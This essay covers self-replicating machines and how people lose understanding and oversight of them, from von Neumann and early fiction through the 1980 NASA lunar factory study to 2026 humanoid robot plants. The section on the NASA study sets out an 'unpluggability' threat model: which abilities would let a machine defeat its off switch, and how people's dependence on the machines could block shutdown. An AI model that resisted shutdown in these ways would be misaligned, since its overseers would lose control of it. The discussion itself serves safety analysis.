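# Self-replicating robots and the loss of human understanding of how they are made

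## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a whole factory, that can build a working copy of itself, which can then build further copies. Nobody has yet built one that works from raw materials without human help. Novelists wrote about the idea in the nineteenth century, mathematicians studied it in the 1940s, and engineers have since drawn up plans for factories that would build more factories.

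Most of the early writing is about conquest. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a book-length history of self-replicating machines, identifies takeover by intelligent machines as perhaps its most prominent theme. A different worry concerns knowledge, and it needs no hostile machines, or even clever ones. If robots build robots, and later robots come from designs that earlier ones produced, people may stop knowing how the machines come into being, why they have the form they have, and how to stop or change them. The argument has five premises:

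1. Machines take over the work of making machines.
2. Machines also change the designs, so that a later machine generation (one round of machines building their successors) differs from anything people drew up.
3. People who no longer practise the work lose process knowledge, which means knowing the steps, materials and settings that go into making a thing.
4. Design documentation (the drawings, specifications, source code, logs and explanations that let someone else make, check or change a product) does not hold everything those people lose.
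5. People who do not understand production cannot oversee it. Oversight here means the ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or change it.

If all five hold, people lose oversight of the machines.

Premise 1 is about copying and premise 2 is about redesign, which makes the loss of understanding worse. If the machines only copy themselves, people once knew how they were made but can lose that knowledge through forgetting and gaps in the records (premises 3 and 4). The old drawings still match the newest machine, so a patient engineer might relearn the trade by studying both. If the machines also redesign themselves, the drawings go out of date, and people may never have known why a new part has its shape. Drift is the growing gap between the machines as built and the machines as people understand them. A machine generation may be much shorter than a human one, so a great deal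 of drift could occur within a single engineer's career.

The design of a self-replicating machine can change with or without deliberate intent. *The Next Evolution* distinguishes machines that copy themselves faithfully, machines that change through heritable mutation, and machines that deliberately design better offspring. Many people who want replicators for manufacturing try to rule out evolution because it might lead to unplanned behaviour. According to the chapter, scientists have not seriously investigated deliberate self-design, though that judgement predates the current wave of AI systems.

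The premise that documentation leaves something out is close to a truism, so the argument depends on whether the missing part is important and whether someone could work it out again. Premise 5 is the most open to dispute. Most drivers can stop a car they could not build. People who don't understand how a machine is made seem most able to stop it, less able to judge it, and least able to change it safely. Anyone who defends the premise has to say which of these abilities would be lost, and whether good measurements could replace understanding, as they would have to in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of automated industry that people judge only by its results.

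### Three kinds of knowledge

"Understanding how something is made" covers several things, and people can have some of them without the others. One example is a cheap ballpoint pen with a small hole in the end of the cap.

Process knowledge of a ballpoint pen includes the metal of the ball, how tightly the socket grips it, how thick the ink should be, and the temperature and pressure for moulding the cap. Design rationale covers why a design is as it is and what would fail if someone changed it. The hole in the cap, for example, lets some air through if a child inhales the cap. Knowledge of results is knowing, from measurements or reports, what a system delivers but not how. For the pen, that means knowing that it writes, lasts a few months and doesn't leak in a pocket.

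A factory's staff could have flawless process knowledge without knowing what the hole in the pen cap is for. Suppose they close the hole to simplify the mould. Every test of the pen's writing would give the same figures as before. A test of airflow through the cap would catch the change, but nobody would think to run one without knowing that airflow matters. So people who have only knowledge of results can miss a loss of design rationale for years, and discover it only when a child chokes on a cap.

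Tacit knowledge is skill that people use in their work but have not written down, often because they do not know they have it. A moulding operator might tell from the sound of the press that a batch will come out brittle, slow the machine a little, and never think to mention it. Tacit knowledge is the main support for the premise about documentation, but records also fail for simpler reasons. For example, the person who drew the hole may have thought its purpose too obvious to note.

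### Von Neumann's constructor, copier and description

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory that helps answer whether a line of machines could carry on with no understanding at all. He was working on a different puzzle at the time. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler each generation, yet a machine that makes another machine seems to need a complete description of the product, plus rules for putting it together. The maker should then be more complicated than the thing it makes, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

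Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts of perhaps a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, pieces that contract like muscles, and others that weld or cut. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, describes the machine's three units. A constructor, A, can build any machine from a description of it. A copier, B, can duplicate any description. A control unit, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. Each description is a chain of coded instructions, in effect a tape, and φ(X) stands for the tape that describes machine X.

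1. The parent is A + B + C, and it carries φ(A + B + C). The tape describes the three units. It does not describe itself.
2. C switches on B, which goes along the tape and duplicates it mark by mark, without interpreting the marks as instructions.
3. C switches on A, which reads one copy, instruction by instruction, and assembles a new A + B + C from the loose parts. A uses up that copy as it goes.
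4. C places an unread copy in the new machine and cuts it loose. The offspring now has what its parent had and can begin again at step 1.

In the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, B makes three copies of the tape: one for A to consume, one for the offspring, and one for the parent to keep. With only two, the parent would pass its last tape to the offspring and could not reproduce again.

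Von Neumann's scheme depends on using the tape in two ways, as instructions to carry out and as marks to copy. A tape that had to describe itself would need to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. B avoids this because it can copy the marks without a description of them. *From Idea to Reality* compares the machine to a huge Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego. Cells similarly use separate machinery to copy DNA and to act on it, although von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

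He also allowed for a fourth unit, D, which can do any other work. Changing the stretch of tape that describes D gives the offspring a different D, and all its descendants inherit the change because B copies the altered marks as accurately as the old ones. The offspring will usually be sterile if the change is to the description of A, B or C instead. B copies a change in the same way whether it was a deliberate improvement or a copying error, which is a hazard for the lunar factory designed for NASA in 1980. Redesigns can therefore be inherited without extra machinery, and offspring can do more than their parents could.

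No part of this scheme has to understand what it is making. B copies marks, and C only operates switches. A needs a rule for carrying out each instruction, but no account of what the finished part is for. Von Neumann thought it better, to begin with, to write the tape as a sequence of building steps than as a plan of the pieces and how they fit together. Such a tape records how to build the machine but leaves out the design rationale. The machines can therefore keep reproducing for any number of generations without any human or machine understanding them.

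That is a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. The scheme doesn't prevent a person from reading the tape, and von Neumann worked with artificial machines because people made them and so know them completely. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the scheme also leaves out fuel, energy and repair. In a real factory, whoever supplied those would have some control over the production line even if they couldn't read its description.

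Even someone who can read the tape might not understand the machine it describes. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann suggested that it is easier to say what simple objects do than to build them, and that the reverse is true of very complicated ones. He supported this with Alan Turing's proof that no machine can work out, for every other machine, whether it will ever finish its task. He also cited a theorem of Kurt Gödel, though Gödel himself, when asked later, could only guess which one. Von Neumann's suggestion is a conjecture, and Turing's proof concerns all possible machines, so an engineer might still understand a particular one. But if von Neumann was right, people could build a machine from a complete description without knowing what they had built.

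### Butler, Forster and Čapek

The worry about self-replicating machines is much older than the theory of how they could work. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it to industrial Britain, where the narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) marvels at machines making machines. Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) added the idea of descent with change. The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, combined the two ideas in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press.

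Butler saw that machinery was already "begetting machinery", but he expected the making of new machines to keep depending on people. In his future, physicians who thoroughly understand the machines treat them when they break down. These people have kept their process knowledge but have still lost control, because they can no longer live without the machines. Butler ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. The letter is half a joke, but it limits the argument, since understanding may be necessary for oversight without being sufficient.

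Nine years later, Butler published *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country. It includes a treatise by one of that country's writers, who grants that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system". The treatise adds two ideas to the argument. The first, which Taylor and Dorin bring out, is that a whole group of machines can reproduce together, much as a city or a society keeps itself going, without any single machine having to copy itself. The definition of a self-replicating machine therefore has to include factories. The second idea is about pace. In the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, the writer fears how fast machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine. He wants people to halt the movement "while we can still check it", which implies that they have limited time to act.

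In *Erewhon*, people still do the work of making the machines breed better. Machines that design their own offspring appeared later, in the pulp magazines. Taylor and Dorin identify them in S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932).

E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) comes closest to the argument about knowledge. Its people live underground in single rooms, and one worldwide Machine feeds them, connects them and repairs itself. Each attendant gets to know his own duties better but understands less of his neighbour's, until nobody understands the Machine as a whole. The "master brains" who once did left "full directions" before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The story is more pessimistic than the premise about documentation, because its records are complete but no living person can put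 them together, and most people treat the user's handbook as scripture.

Forster also conveys well what it is like to have only knowledge of results. The residents notice gasping sounds in the music and a stink in the bathwater. They complain at first, then get used to it. Then the beds fail to appear, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Late in the collapse, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the workings of the central power station in France. Forster's Machine maintains itself but never reproduces, so the story is relevant to lost skill and useless records but hardly to redesign.

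Taylor and Dorin describe the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, as artificial people made of biochemical material. The robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, while humans hold the senior posts. The written formula for the living material is kept in a safe. When the robots revolt and surround the factory, the people inside have only the formula left to bargain with, because without it the robots cannot make more of their kind and will die out as the existing ones fail.

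According to *The Next Evolution*, Čapek is the only one of these early authors to engage significantly with human control over the robots' reproduction. He adds the question of where the description needed to make a robot is kept. Unlike von Neumann's machines, which each carry a copy, Čapek's robots have none, and doing nearly all the work of the factory has not taught them the one step they lack. The people who keep the formula in a safe would not need to understand it to withhold it. This is a real but narrow exception to the claim that people cannot oversee what they do not understand. Withholding the formula can stop the robots from reproducing, but it does not enable anyone to alter a robot, and it works only until the robots have a copy.

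## The self-replicating lunar factory designed for NASA in 1980

In the summer of 1980, a team of four at a NASA study in California tried to plan a factory that would have only lunar soil and sunlight, whereas von Neumann had given his machine an endless supply of finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the team's work as a long chapter in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The chapter covers subjects from the chemistry of the soil to the problem of switching such a factory off.

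*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the study's leaders had informally agreed to avoid anything as controversial as full self-replication, but that NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody look at it. Robert Freitas was one of the four people who then formed a team, so this is a participant's account. NASA's next leadership declined to pay for a follow-up, and the factory remains a paper design produced in a few weeks.

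A self-replicating factory was attractive because it could produce goods much faster than an ordinary one. A NASA workshop had estimated in 1979 that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to produce a million tons of solar cells. The same mass of machinery could do it in under 20 years if it first made more machinery.

### A seed that grows into a factory

*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the chapter, contains two designs. In one, a complete factory builds three copies of itself and then starts making goods, so three rounds of copying give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. In the other, a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and expands outwards as a disc. It can also build new seeds and send them elsewhere. Most of the team's numbers are for the seed design.

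The seed has eight subsystems. Mining robots strip the soil around the site, and paving robots use focused sunlight to melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Radio beacons guide the robots. A chemical plant on the floor separates the soil into minerals and extracts the elements with acid. Fabrication machines turn these elements into parts, including electronics, and assembly robots put the parts together and install the finished machines at the rim. A central computer supervises the work, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power.

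Unpacking the seed would take a year. It would then measure 120 metres across and should make 100 tons of its own components a year. The team chose 120 metres and 100 tons as trial values, then checked whether the components would fit. It chose 100 tons partly because that roughly matched the payload of four Apollo missions. The components came to between 63 and 146 tons, and the team called its values "only crude estimates". These estimates make a factory of about this size look plausible, but they don't show that it would work.

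If each seed builds its own copy, there are N seeds after T = 1 + log₂N working years. After ten working years there are 512 seeds, or a single factory of the same total mass, producing 51,200 tons a year. Growth is faster if all the machines help build each new copy, in which case T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, and ten working years give 12,367 seeds and about 1.2 million tons a year. The team's claim that output could reach a million tons a year within ten years depends on this cooperation and on counting in working years. Each working year takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because the solar roof is idle during the lunar night. Even without cooperation, an engineer who saw the seed land could see the machinery double nine times in twenty calendar years.

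### Closure

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and operations that it supplies without outside help. The team considered closure of matter, energy and information. Information closure means that the factory directs all its own work.

Designing for closure of parts is circular. Engineers list every part, find the ones the factory cannot make, and add machines to make them, but those machines add their own parts to the list. The list stops growing only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. The team saw no reason in principle why it should not stop, since the world's industry already makes all its own machines with people's help, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

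The team could calculate how much lunar soil the factory's materials would require, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) also presented this calculation at a conference. For a given chemical element, O is its share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil's mass, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant extracts, which the team set at 93%. The extraction ratio R = O/(E × I) is the number of kilograms of soil that the plant must process to get enough of that element for each kilogram of factory.

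If half the factory is iron, and lunar soil is 13.2% iron, R is 0.5/(0.93 × 0.132), or about 4. If another 0.1% of the factory is chlorine, of which the soil contains about 26 parts per million, R rises to 42, so the chlorine requires about ten times as much digging as the iron. If the factory digs less than that, it gets only part of the chlorine it needs. The team calculated the factory's overall closure by adding up the amount of each element it would get and dividing by its total mass.

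Complete closure would take 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory if the factory used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. The lunar design used only 18 elements and would take 45 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for more than 90% closure. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and ship the rest from Earth as "vitamins", which might include microchips and ball bearings.

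In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team argued that a demonstration could begin immediately, with one robot assembling another from supplied parts. The second robot would then have to build a third to prove that it had inherited the ability to reproduce. Later stages would increase both closure and difficulty by replacing the supplied parts with metal bars and sheets, and finally with ore.

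A factory could make 95% of itself by mass and still need every chip from Earth, so the percentage is a poor measure of independence. Whoever ships the chips can stop the factory from reproducing, so incomplete closure also gives people some control.

### Remote control and the off switch

The chapter starts with people firmly in charge. Later factories need not be exact copies of the first, because people could improve or enlarge them "by remote design and control". In the design for complete factories, each factory hands command to its offspring, but people can override it at any time. The team also considered having workers on Earth drive the machines directly, or supervise while the computer handled routine work. It concentrated on full autonomy partly because that was the harder engineering problem.

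In Section 5.5, on the implications of such factories, the team was much less sure that people could control them. It had little time to work on this section and offered it as a plan for further study. The team proposed two main ways to limit the number of factories. The instructions could contain a counter that drops by one with each generation and ends replication at zero. People could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power of one factory or all of them. The team thought this should be comparatively easy, because a factory generates its power in one place, whereas a living thing does so in every cell. The team was more worried about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, because they might become too numerous to control. Its suggestions included building other machines to prey on them.

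The team then considered whether a machine could prevent people from switching it off, which it called the "unpluggability problem". It reached no firm conclusion, but it listed four abilities that the machine would need:

- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding its own hardware

The team thought that a machine lacking even one of these probably could not defeat its switch, but the lunar factory would need most of them. It would have to inspect itself and replace its own parts to make repairs. The team also thought that any machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings would probably have to reprogram itself to some extent. The main barrier left would be the need to form new concepts. Leaving the switch out of the stored instructions would probably not hide it from the machine, because Richard Laing, another of the four, had already published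 designs for machines that reproduce by examining their own structure.

The team also wanted the factories to resist corrupting commands from outside. A shutdown order would also come from outside, so every generation of factories must be able to recognise a genuine one. People might also come to depend on the factories too much to shut them down, as Butler feared. As an example of such dependence, the team asked whether anyone could "unplug" the Social Security Administration.

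The team made one direct prediction about knowledge, which was that individual people would understand "decreasing fractions" of what the whole machine does. It gave no evidence for this. Even if the prediction is right, people might still understand the machine collectively, just as the staff of an oil refinery can run it together although none of them understands all of it. The team also expected that offspring would differ from their parents to suit new surroundings, and that the main program would grow with each generation. This is more troubling because the machines could then be changing their own description during the long periods when the team expected them to be under their own control. The team never reconciled this with the start of its chapter, where humans do the design remotely.

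### Carried and broadcast descriptions

In the lunar design, each factory holds the instructions for building the next and passes on a copy. Freitas and Merkle describe an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which the machines carry no plans and an outside source sends them instructions. They compare it to a cell, which makes proteins by following messages from the nucleus and stops making them if the messages are blocked.

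Whether the machines carry their plans or receive them by broadcast greatly affects how people can stop replication. To stop machines that carry their plans, people have to signal every one or rely on a limit set before launch, and a machine with a broken receiver keeps building. With broadcast plans, people only have to stop transmitting, and a machine stops on its own if its receiver breaks. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar rule from televised robot fights, where a robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its remote-control signal.

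A broadcast gives people control only while the machines have no copy of the instructions, as with the formula in Čapek's safe. A machine with enough memory could record the broadcast. One that could inspect itself, as Laing proposed, might work out a description of its own design without receiving any. Broadcasting is therefore safest with machines that have little memory and cannot examine themselves, but such machines would also be bad at repairs.

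The effects on human knowledge are more mixed. When every machine carries the plan, people who lost their own copy could recover it from any working machine. But nothing forces them to keep theirs up to date, and after a few rounds of redesign on the Moon, the copy on Earth might describe a factory that no longer exists. When the plan is broadcast to the machines instead, the master copy has to be current, because the machines build only what it specifies. But if people lose the master copy, they can't recover it from the machines.

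Even an up-to-date master copy may not include the reasons for the design. Freitas and Merkle think that less abstract instructions should generally make replicators safer. A machine has little to interpret in a command to move an arm three millimetres to the left, but a human reader would learn less about the part's purpose from that command than from a drawing. If a program writes the broadcasts, people might be able to switch off the transmitter even though none of them has read the plan.

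Freitas and Merkle also helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules from around 2000 for machines built at the scale of molecules. The rules recommend that these machines depend on broadcast instructions, have expiry dates, and be traceable through records. If a device carries its own plan, the plan should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A faulty copy then could not reproduce, so the error would not alter later generations. Encryption also puts human knowledge at risk, because people who lose the key can no longer read the plan.

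### Copying errors over a hundred generations

The descriptions that the machines carry could in theory change through copying errors alone, even if no one redesigned them. The NASA team recognized that if one machine began to reproduce more and do less of its other work, its offspring would inherit the change and might soon outnumber the other machines.

Suppose the description has L bits, and each bit has a chance e of being copied wrongly. If errors occur independently, the chance of a faultless copy is (1 − e)^L. If nothing repairs errors between generations, the chance that the description is still faultless after g generations is (1 − e)^(Lg), which is very close to exp(−eLg) when e is tiny.

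The table shows the chance that a line of machines is still faultless after 100 generations. One column assumes a round 10 billion bits, and the other uses the NASA team's estimate that describing the seed takes 272 billion bits. That estimate includes 100 billion bits for a map of the landing site, which the offspring might not need.

| Error rate per bit | 10 billion bits | 272 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
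| 10⁻⁹ | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹² | 37% | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.9% | 97% |

At an error rate of one in a billion, a machine copying 10 billion bits makes about ten errors. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a line of machines would still have a 37% chance of being faultless after 100,000 generations, or 200,000 years at two years per generation.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, report that space systems routinely achieve error rates of 10⁻⁹, and consider 10⁻¹⁵ desirable for self-replicating machines on the Moon. They propose reaching the lower rate with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so the receiver can find and correct errors. The simplest method is to keep three copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy has an independent error rate of 10⁻⁹, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies have an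 error in the same bit, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Real errors are not always independent, since a burst of radiation or a faulty copier could damage all three copies at once. Ellery and Eiben also consider repetition wasteful and prefer codes that correct errors with fewer extra bits. They cite work showing that the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially, so a target of 10⁻¹⁵ does not seem to require excessive resources.

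But the calculation follows only one line of descent. If a million machines each copy 10 billion bits at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, they will make about ten errors in total. Most would probably do nothing or break the machine, but one that made a machine copy itself faster could spread. A builder would therefore want every new machine to check its description against a trusted original before starting work, and to shut down if the two differed.

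### Whether to let the machines evolve

Ellery and Eiben treat error correction as one layer of a defence. They would also fix the settings of the machines' neural networks so that the networks cannot learn, and prevent the machines from transmitting to one another. Two further layers involve withholding supplies, one of certain metals from a central mine at the Moon's south pole and the other of ordinary salt from Earth, which the machines would need for some of their magnets and for silicone plastics.

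The salt is a deliberate gap in closure, and how well it works depends on the chemistry. By the NASA team's figures, lunar soil contains a fair amount of sodium and a little chlorine, so a machine that could process enough soil and extract the chlorine efficiently might not need the shipment. Ellery and Eiben also point out that central supply points become bottlenecks as the population grows. The ban on learning is a problem too, because the machines' circuits would vary slightly in manufacture and need some adjustment.

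Ellery and Eiben also consider a stricter option, in which a central factory builds every machine. Eiben had proposed such a system, called EvoSphere, in which robot designs combine and vary freely but only one production centre can turn them into robots. People can close the centre, though existing robots would keep running. They reject central production as impractical for the lunar project because it would lose most of the advantage of self-replication.

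The main case for permitting evolution is that people might be able to steer it with a fitness function, a score that decides which designs reproduce. Ellery had used this method to evolve the chassis of a planetary rover, scoring each design on how hard the vehicle could pull. But he and Eiben consider it an open question how to build such a score into a machine that reproduces on its own. They doubt that people could keep full control, and argue that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety.

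The warning goes too far as a general rule. The study's own plan consists of partial controls, and two ways of cutting off supplies are better than none. The warning makes more sense for steering, because a population of machines could keep improving its score while changing in ways nobody was checking.

Ellery and Eiben say some evolutionary divergence is inevitable in a growing population, and accept that error correction may only slow it. But at the error rates they want, copying errors would change very little over any period people are likely to plan for. Most of the drift would have to come from deliberate redesign, by people on Earth or by factories adapting to new ground. Error correction would not prevent this, because it only ensures that a copy matches its original, and a redesign replaces the original.

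## The humanoid robot factories of 2026

On 12 September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, which it promotes with the phrase "robots building robots". People still work there, and it starts from finished parts rather than from soil and sunlight, as the lunar factory would have. But it has been built, so it gives some idea of what people stop doing, and might stop knowing, when robots join the production line.

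The plant makes the legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. UBTECH plans to produce more than 10,000 robots a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. Diario TI's *Con tecnología de Siemens, UBTECH inaugura una fábrica* (2026) cautions that this rate is a design figure and that no count of finished robots was available yet. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about as many as the new plant could make in five weeks at full capacity. Ten thousand robots at ten minutes each take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts, so the target doesn't require night work.

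### Who does what at Liuzhou

The fullest description comes from 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, a news report that stays close to UBTECH's account. The humanoids mostly fetch and carry, while simpler machines help with assembly. 张 and 刘 call this human-machine collaboration but say little about the humans. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that workers still do some precision assembly, and Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes robot arms that help workers tighten screws.

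| Work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Unstacking pallets, loading and carrying parts | UBTECH's own Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots, with driverless vehicles |
| Lifting and turning heavy parts | Power-assisted arms and rotating work tables |
| Tightening screws | Automated tightening stations, and workers with help from robot arms |
| Other precision assembly | Special-purpose machines, robot arms and workers |
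| Scheduling, deliveries to stations and quality records | Yanshee MOM, a management program that UBTECH developed with Siemens |
| Planning and simulating the line | People at UBTECH and Siemens |
| Designing the robots | People at UBTECH, with design software from Siemens |

MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do. Exame's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a fábrica chinesa* (2026) reports that machines in final assembly work with little or no human supervision, but gives no source. That claim is hard to reconcile with the accounts of workers on the line.

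The robots' known performance is another reason for doubt. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* (2026) reports a 75% success rate for an AI system that UBTECH tested on unloading goods in a laboratory. Neither figure comes from Liuzhou, but a robot that fails one time in four needs a person nearby to step in.

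According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nhà máy UBTech ứng dụng bản sao số*, every robot the plant makes has a serial number linked to a digital file, which records where its parts came from, the torque on its screws and its test results. A robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds, so at its full speed of one robot every ten minutes, the plant would have to tighten about 200 screws a minute. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests and a visual inspection from all sides. At full speed, at least 24 robots would be undergoing tests at any moment.

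The plant's log holds far more process knowledge than a worker with a screwdriver would write down. If a joint works loose after two years, an engineer can look up how tightly the plant fastened it. But the log doesn't record why the designer chose that torque, or what would crack if somebody raised it by a tenth. This design rationale has to come from the designers or their files. EU law requires manufacturers that sell machines in the European Union to keep some of those files.

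For now, UBTECH can still ask the designers, and its engineers can test changes to the line on a full-scale digital model of the plant before making them. But the company relies heavily on outside tools. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported in March that UBTECH had agreed to give priority to Siemens software for product design, simulation, process planning and production management, with Siemens providing training. Such arrangements are ordinary in industry, but this one means that another company already holds some of the knowledge of how the plant runs.

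### XPENG's new line and FANUC's old one

The electric-car maker XPENG started a humanoid production line in Guangzhou four days before UBTECH. XPENG (2026) announced that more than 80% of the line's core processes were automatic. It did not define a core process, so the figure can't be compared with anything at Liuzhou, and it doesn't measure closure. People designed this line too. TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026) credits XPENG's own team, and the company's chairman said they had no model to follow.

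At the launch, the first robot, called IRON, walked off the line by itself. humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that one finished robot does not demonstrate volume production. At the time, XPENG planned to start mass production by the end of 2026. In November, XPENG (2026) said it would start in January 2027, with a design rate of one robot every two and a half minutes.

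IRON will first work as a shop assistant. XPENG has automated humanoid production much as it automates car production, and the humanoids take no part in it. UBTECH has gone slightly further towards replication, since a Cruzr at Liuzhou can carry parts for another Cruzr.

XPENG's line matters more for its inspection process, which has over 600 checkpoints that use AI. When an AI system inspects a robot, people have only the system's report that it came out right, not the first-hand knowledge they would get from inspecting it themselves. They would need a separate check to find a kind of defect that the system regularly misses.

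In Munich, the German company Agile Robots also uses robots to assemble robots. People still build the hands and do the final assembly (Koetsier, 2026, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*).

Using robots to build robots is less new than the publicity suggests. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has done it for decades. *Fade to Black*, a 2003 article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield in the magazine Business 2.0, described a FANUC factory where robots had been building about 50 robots every 24 hours since 2001 and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. FANUC turned off the lights, heating and air conditioning there. UBTECH's target works out to 48 robots in an eight-hour shift, though a humanoid is more complicated to build than an arm.

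FANUC's robots have been building robots for about 25 years, and the company has continued to design new models. Evidently people can hand over much of production and still understand the product, which is a problem for any simple argument that automation leads to lost understanding. But running a factory for 30 days without a supervisor is very different from running it for decades without engineers. A company that designs its own products also has a commercial reason to employ people who understand them, and that reason would weaken if machines took over the design too.

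### Where a bearing comes from

None of these plants is anywhere near full closure, and it takes only one small part to see this. A humanoid's joints turn on bearings, which Sözcü lists with motors, gearboxes and sensors among the parts available from China's supply network. Whoever the supplier is, the route back from a ball bearing is much the same:

1. A bearing factory fits hardened steel balls between two grooved steel rings. Its grinding machines finish the grooves to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.
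2. The steel comes from a steelworks, typically as an alloy with about 1% carbon and 1.5% chromium. The steelworks removes gas from the molten metal, because oxygen leaves hard specks where cracks can start.
3. The chromium comes from a smelter, which gets its ore from a mine, often in South Africa.
4. The grinding machines come from a machine-tool maker, and their spindles turn on very precise bearings.

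So a robot factory that made its own bearings would also have to make grinding machines, which need bearings themselves. The NASA team ran into this circular problem when it tried to list every part of its lunar factory. Nothing in UBTECH's description of Liuzhou suggests that any of the four steps takes place there. Making a computer chip would take more steps, with more specialised machinery at each one.

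A UBTECH vice-president quoted by NDTV thinks it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components without the Chinese supply chain unless the company gave up its cost advantage entirely. Robots and people share the assembly work at the Liuzhou factory, so it has not reached even the first demonstration that the NASA team proposed, in which one robot assembles another from supplied parts.

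Low closure leaves people some control and also spreads knowledge of how the robots are made across different companies. The staff of a bearing factory know how to make bearings whether or not anyone at UBTECH does. But each company in the supply chain could automate separately, for its own reasons. The bearing factory might need fewer people one year and the steelworks the next. Together they could come close to running without human labour, even though no single plant resembled a self-replicating machine.

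### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks it is a mistake to imagine factories full of humanoids building humanoids. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that humanoids are too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. They suit the jobs left over in factories designed for human workers. Simpler machines, which few people call robots, already make most of the movements in a factory.

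Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. A company could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots, each of which makes the whole product. Or it could build a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each of which makes one motion and passes the product along. If every motion takes the same time, both arrangements make the same number of products per hour. But if a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products for the same money.

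Those two ratios are illustrations, not measurements, and the 1,000 special devices repay their cost only if the product stays the same for long enough. Humanoids change quickly, as 张 and 刘 point out, and UBTECH chose rotating work tables over a fixed assembly line so that it could switch between models. Even so, the division of labour at Liuzhou partly supports Drexler's argument, because the humanoids move boxes while a purpose-built system tightens screws.

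The cost of designing so many special machines and making their parts holds back the kind of automation Drexler describes. He expects AI to take over much of the design. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers could then make the parts with little labour. Assembling the machines would still require something like human dexterity, but he considers this minor because each machine needs assembling only once. As an early sign, he cites a BBC interview with the head of a company that makes a chess-playing robot, who claimed that AI had helped with the engineering and brought the cost down from around $40,000 to $1,000. This is one businessman's account of a toy, so it is weak evidence for a change across industry.

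If Drexler is right, counting humanoids on factory floors is a poor way to watch for the loss of human understanding. The loss would start in the design office, and it would depend more on machines changing the designs than on machines doing the work. The self-replicating unit would be a whole network of factories, as the writer in *Erewhon* suspected, and few of its machines would resemble the machines that made them.

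People might or might not find such a network harder to understand than a hall full of humanoids. Anyone can see what a device does if it only pushes a pin into a hole, whereas a humanoid's skill may lie in a neural network that nobody can read. But a person or program has fitted each device to its neighbours and to the product, so an engineer could know all 1,000 motions and still not know which of them were safe to change.

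### Supervisors who no longer do the work

Leaving the routine work to machines and having people step in when something goes wrong is harder than it sounds. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

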